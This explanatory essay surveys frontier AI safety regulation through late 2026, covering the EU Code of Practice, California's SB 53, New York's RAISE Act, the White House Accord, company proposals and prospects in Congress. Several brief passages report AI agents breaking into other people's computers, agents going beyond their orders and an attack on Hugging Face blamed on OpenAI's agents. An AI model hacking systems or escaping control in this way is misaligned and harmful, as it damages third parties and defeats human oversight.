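When Anthropic published the first major framework in 2023, no law required one. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives few details. Independent experts, advised by companies and campaigners, supplied those details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. A company that signs the Code writes a framework much like Anthropic's. In it, the company sorts risks into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, sets safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models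 will reach the next one.

The Code also brought in outsiders. Signatories send their frameworks, and a report on each model, to the AI Office of the European Commission, though the public may see only a summary. They normally have outside evaluators test their models, and they report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but must justify its choice to the AI Office.

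California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that covers their danger thresholds, their safeguards, the security of their model weights and the risks of using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

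The law's most important addition is a penalty for a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In 2023, a company that broke its framework faced only criticism. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter than California's law when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. The final Act gives companies less time to report incidents than California does, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

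| | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks of 2023 | None | None | Up to the company |
| EU Code and AI Act | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | Up to the company |
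| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to the company |

Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, adds an annual independent audit. California's legislators considered requiring audits too, but removed the requirement before the final vote. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders could rarely do before. But the company sets its own thresholds, so it can pass the audit with a weak framework.

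A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the European Union, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. In the compliance condition described earlier, $1 million adds almost nothing to *L* for a company whose new model may earn billions. California's law probably relies more on the embarrassment of a public case than on the fine.

### What applies in December 2026

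The European duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers had to start registering in November. The Illinois law is too new for its audits to have a track record.

Enforcement has barely started. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. As of early December, neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier AI company.

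Because of the law, the watchdog's complaint could cite a legal duty instead of a broken promise. But only California's attorney general can take a company to court over that duty, and because OpenAI had written the rule, it could still argue about what the rule meant.

### How the companies' practices helped lawmakers

Voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers wording that had already been tried. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the companies' commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He thought that researchers might take decades to understand the risks of AI properly, and that governments should therefore encourage companies to try things and revise them quickly. Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's early preference for disclosure laws.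 He feared that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

The practices also trained people. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute learned to test frontier models because companies chose to give them access. A law requiring such tests would need those testers immediately.

A company that already follows a practice has less reason to oppose a law requiring it, and may want one. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called for a federal disclosure standard in June 2025. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such information, but warned that their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three months later. The law added little to its costs and bound rivals that might otherwise have published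 less. OpenAI has made the competitive argument openly, saying in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* that shared standards are needed so that companies "who exercise greater caution" don't fall behind.

Similarly, the NIH guidelines made the agreement biologists reached at Asilomar a condition of funding. But the companies' frameworks explain the content of the AI laws better than they explain why the laws exist. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Anthropic published its policy.

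### How they can hold the law back

Voluntary action may also make people less interested in a law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019) through experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. When companies adopted even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

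These experiments measured what people said they wanted, and a legislature may respond more to lobbying or a disaster. They also concerned pollution, which most people understand better than AI. Still, the result gives companies a reason to agree among themselves on mild rules before lawmakers demand strict ones.

OpenAI tried more directly to substitute one set of rules for another. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request had some merit, because some overlap between the rules is wasteful, but it would have let a company satisfy a state law by signing a voluntary document. The final law lets California accept equivalent federal rules only for reporting incidents.

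A norm can also entrench a low standard. New York's legislators voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but the final law was close to California's, which mainly requires companies to write a framework and follow it. Companies could accept that law because most of them already had a framework.

Making a promise enforceable can also lead a company to promise less. For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a company may write one submission for the law and another "for real". One innocent explanation is that lawyers want precise text where a mistake can lead to a fine. But the law doesn't enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary document, so the public gains least from it on the promises a company finds hardest to keep.

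### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

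- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, including for help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

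The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

On paper, the Accord calls for more outside scrutiny than California's SB 53, which requires neither an auditor nor a board committee. It could therefore become the draft of a stronger law. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

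The Accord could just as easily postpone a law. The largest American developers all signed it, and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found the strongest effect in that situation. Yet there is little sign that the Accord satisfied voters. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI, though the share might have been even higher without the Accord. Companies had recently admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers, so a promise to do better may not have reassured people much.

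Amodei asked for a law two months after signing. He argued that a single company can endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In June 2026, Amodei had argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted the American government to treat frontier models somewhat as it treats aeroplanes, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. His essay of 30 November went further, because it would let the government intervene while a model is still in training. Diario TI describes his five principles:

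- Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
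- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Anthropic already does some version of the first four, so Amodei is again proposing to turn a company's practice into law. The fifth would require much more, because a regulator would have to decide what level of ability is too dangerous and whether safety had kept up. His essay gives no figures for either.

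Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies. He also opposes broad *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lotz reports that he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Complying with the new rules would not protect a careless company from liability.

OpenAI's essay of the same day also proposed capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit, to pass the first one, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have grown more capable. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI imagines companies agreeing on the standards and gives the government no specific role.

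OpenAI once described such agreements as a first step. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that companies adopt safety rules voluntarily, that individual countries then adopt them, and that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency eventually inspect the most powerful systems. It also mentioned limiting how fast frontier AI could improve each year. Three years later, OpenAI's most detailed proposal still mainly concerned what companies should agree among themselves.

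### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, accuses Amodei of inviting it. He argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulation designed for companies that can afford many lawyers lets established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never says how to control the officials who could switch it off.

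His first point is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei's plan would place no obligations on a start-up until it reached the frontier, and by then it would need billions of dollars for computers anyway. His second point is good, because the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how a government can use its power against a company that annoys it. For this reason, Amodei's June proposal would limit the government's blocking power to four named risks, and it also called for protection against political favouritism.

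Other critics fear that the rules would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they write that regulators who judged models one by one might therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The AI Futures Project had already warned that companies would press risk assessors to find their models safe. It saw an advantage in simpler rules, such as requiring companies to use a fixed share of their computing power to serve customers, because auditors can count computers more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

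The most damaging accusation concerns Anthropic's record in Washington. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company has supported exactly one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state laws and stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts Anthropic will continue to oppose strong laws in practice.

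Anthropic's record in the states is better. It supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei campaigned in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state regulation. But those laws mostly required what Anthropic was already doing. A fairer test of Bullock's prediction would be a federal bill that let a regulator stop Anthropic's next training run. Bullock proposes this test, inviting others to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

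### Prospects in Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about dangerous models.

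Several proposals build on what companies and states already do. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible for technology, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*. She has also drafted a bill that would make developers liable for some of the harm their systems cause.

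A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. No company has such a policy, so little of the bill is based on industry practice.

Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Supporters may do better by attaching AI rules to a defence or budget bill that Trump needs to sign. Some Republicans might help. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has introduced a bill on AI developers' liability, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

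The two parties will also fight over state laws. The White House's plan for federal legislation would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum. The National Law Review's briefing therefore predicts that the state laws will survive and that a comprehensive federal law may have to wait until after 2028, unless there is a major accident. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

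Congress can put pressure on companies without passing a law. In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five companies to report any safety incident to Congress within 48 hours of finding it. The companies could ignore that request while the Democrats were in the minority. From January, the same committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which gives the companies a much better reason to answer.

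### Armies and other countries

AI laws largely exempt the most powerful users. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the lawful activities of the federal government, and companies may remove national security information from the documents they publish. A company that sells a model to an army still has to follow the rules for developers, but a government that trained its own model in secret would escape most of them. These exemptions also protect the people who stand to gain the most power from AI.

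American law can't bind a company in China that does no business in the United States. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, besides export controls on advanced chips. These measures might keep China behind, but they give it no reason to adopt the same rules.

The two governments have agreed on little so far. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel, but neither government has announced any limit on the models its companies may train.

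Rules about how states use AI may be easier to agree on than limits on development, because a state can accept them without falling behind its rivals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, grew out of the older ban on using gas.

A treaty could start with nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use them. Neither country gains much from letting software start a nuclear war, so they give up little by making this promise. However, a foreign inspector would struggle to confirm that a missile command obeyed it.

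Cyberattacks are another candidate. In 2015 the members of the United Nations endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A treaty could make that norm binding for attacks by AI agents and hold a government responsible for agents it releases, even if they go beyond their orders. Victims often struggle to prove who attacked them, and governments already break the norm, so this treaty would be harder to uphold.

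Governments could build on the hotline by adding a duty to warn. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention requiring a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that might spread radiation across its borders. A similar rule could require a government to warn others when an AI agent escapes and starts attacking computers abroad. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the mid-July attack on Hugging Face. A government can't pass on a warning before the company knows what its agents have done, so such a treaty would depend on national laws that make companies monitor their models and report quickly.
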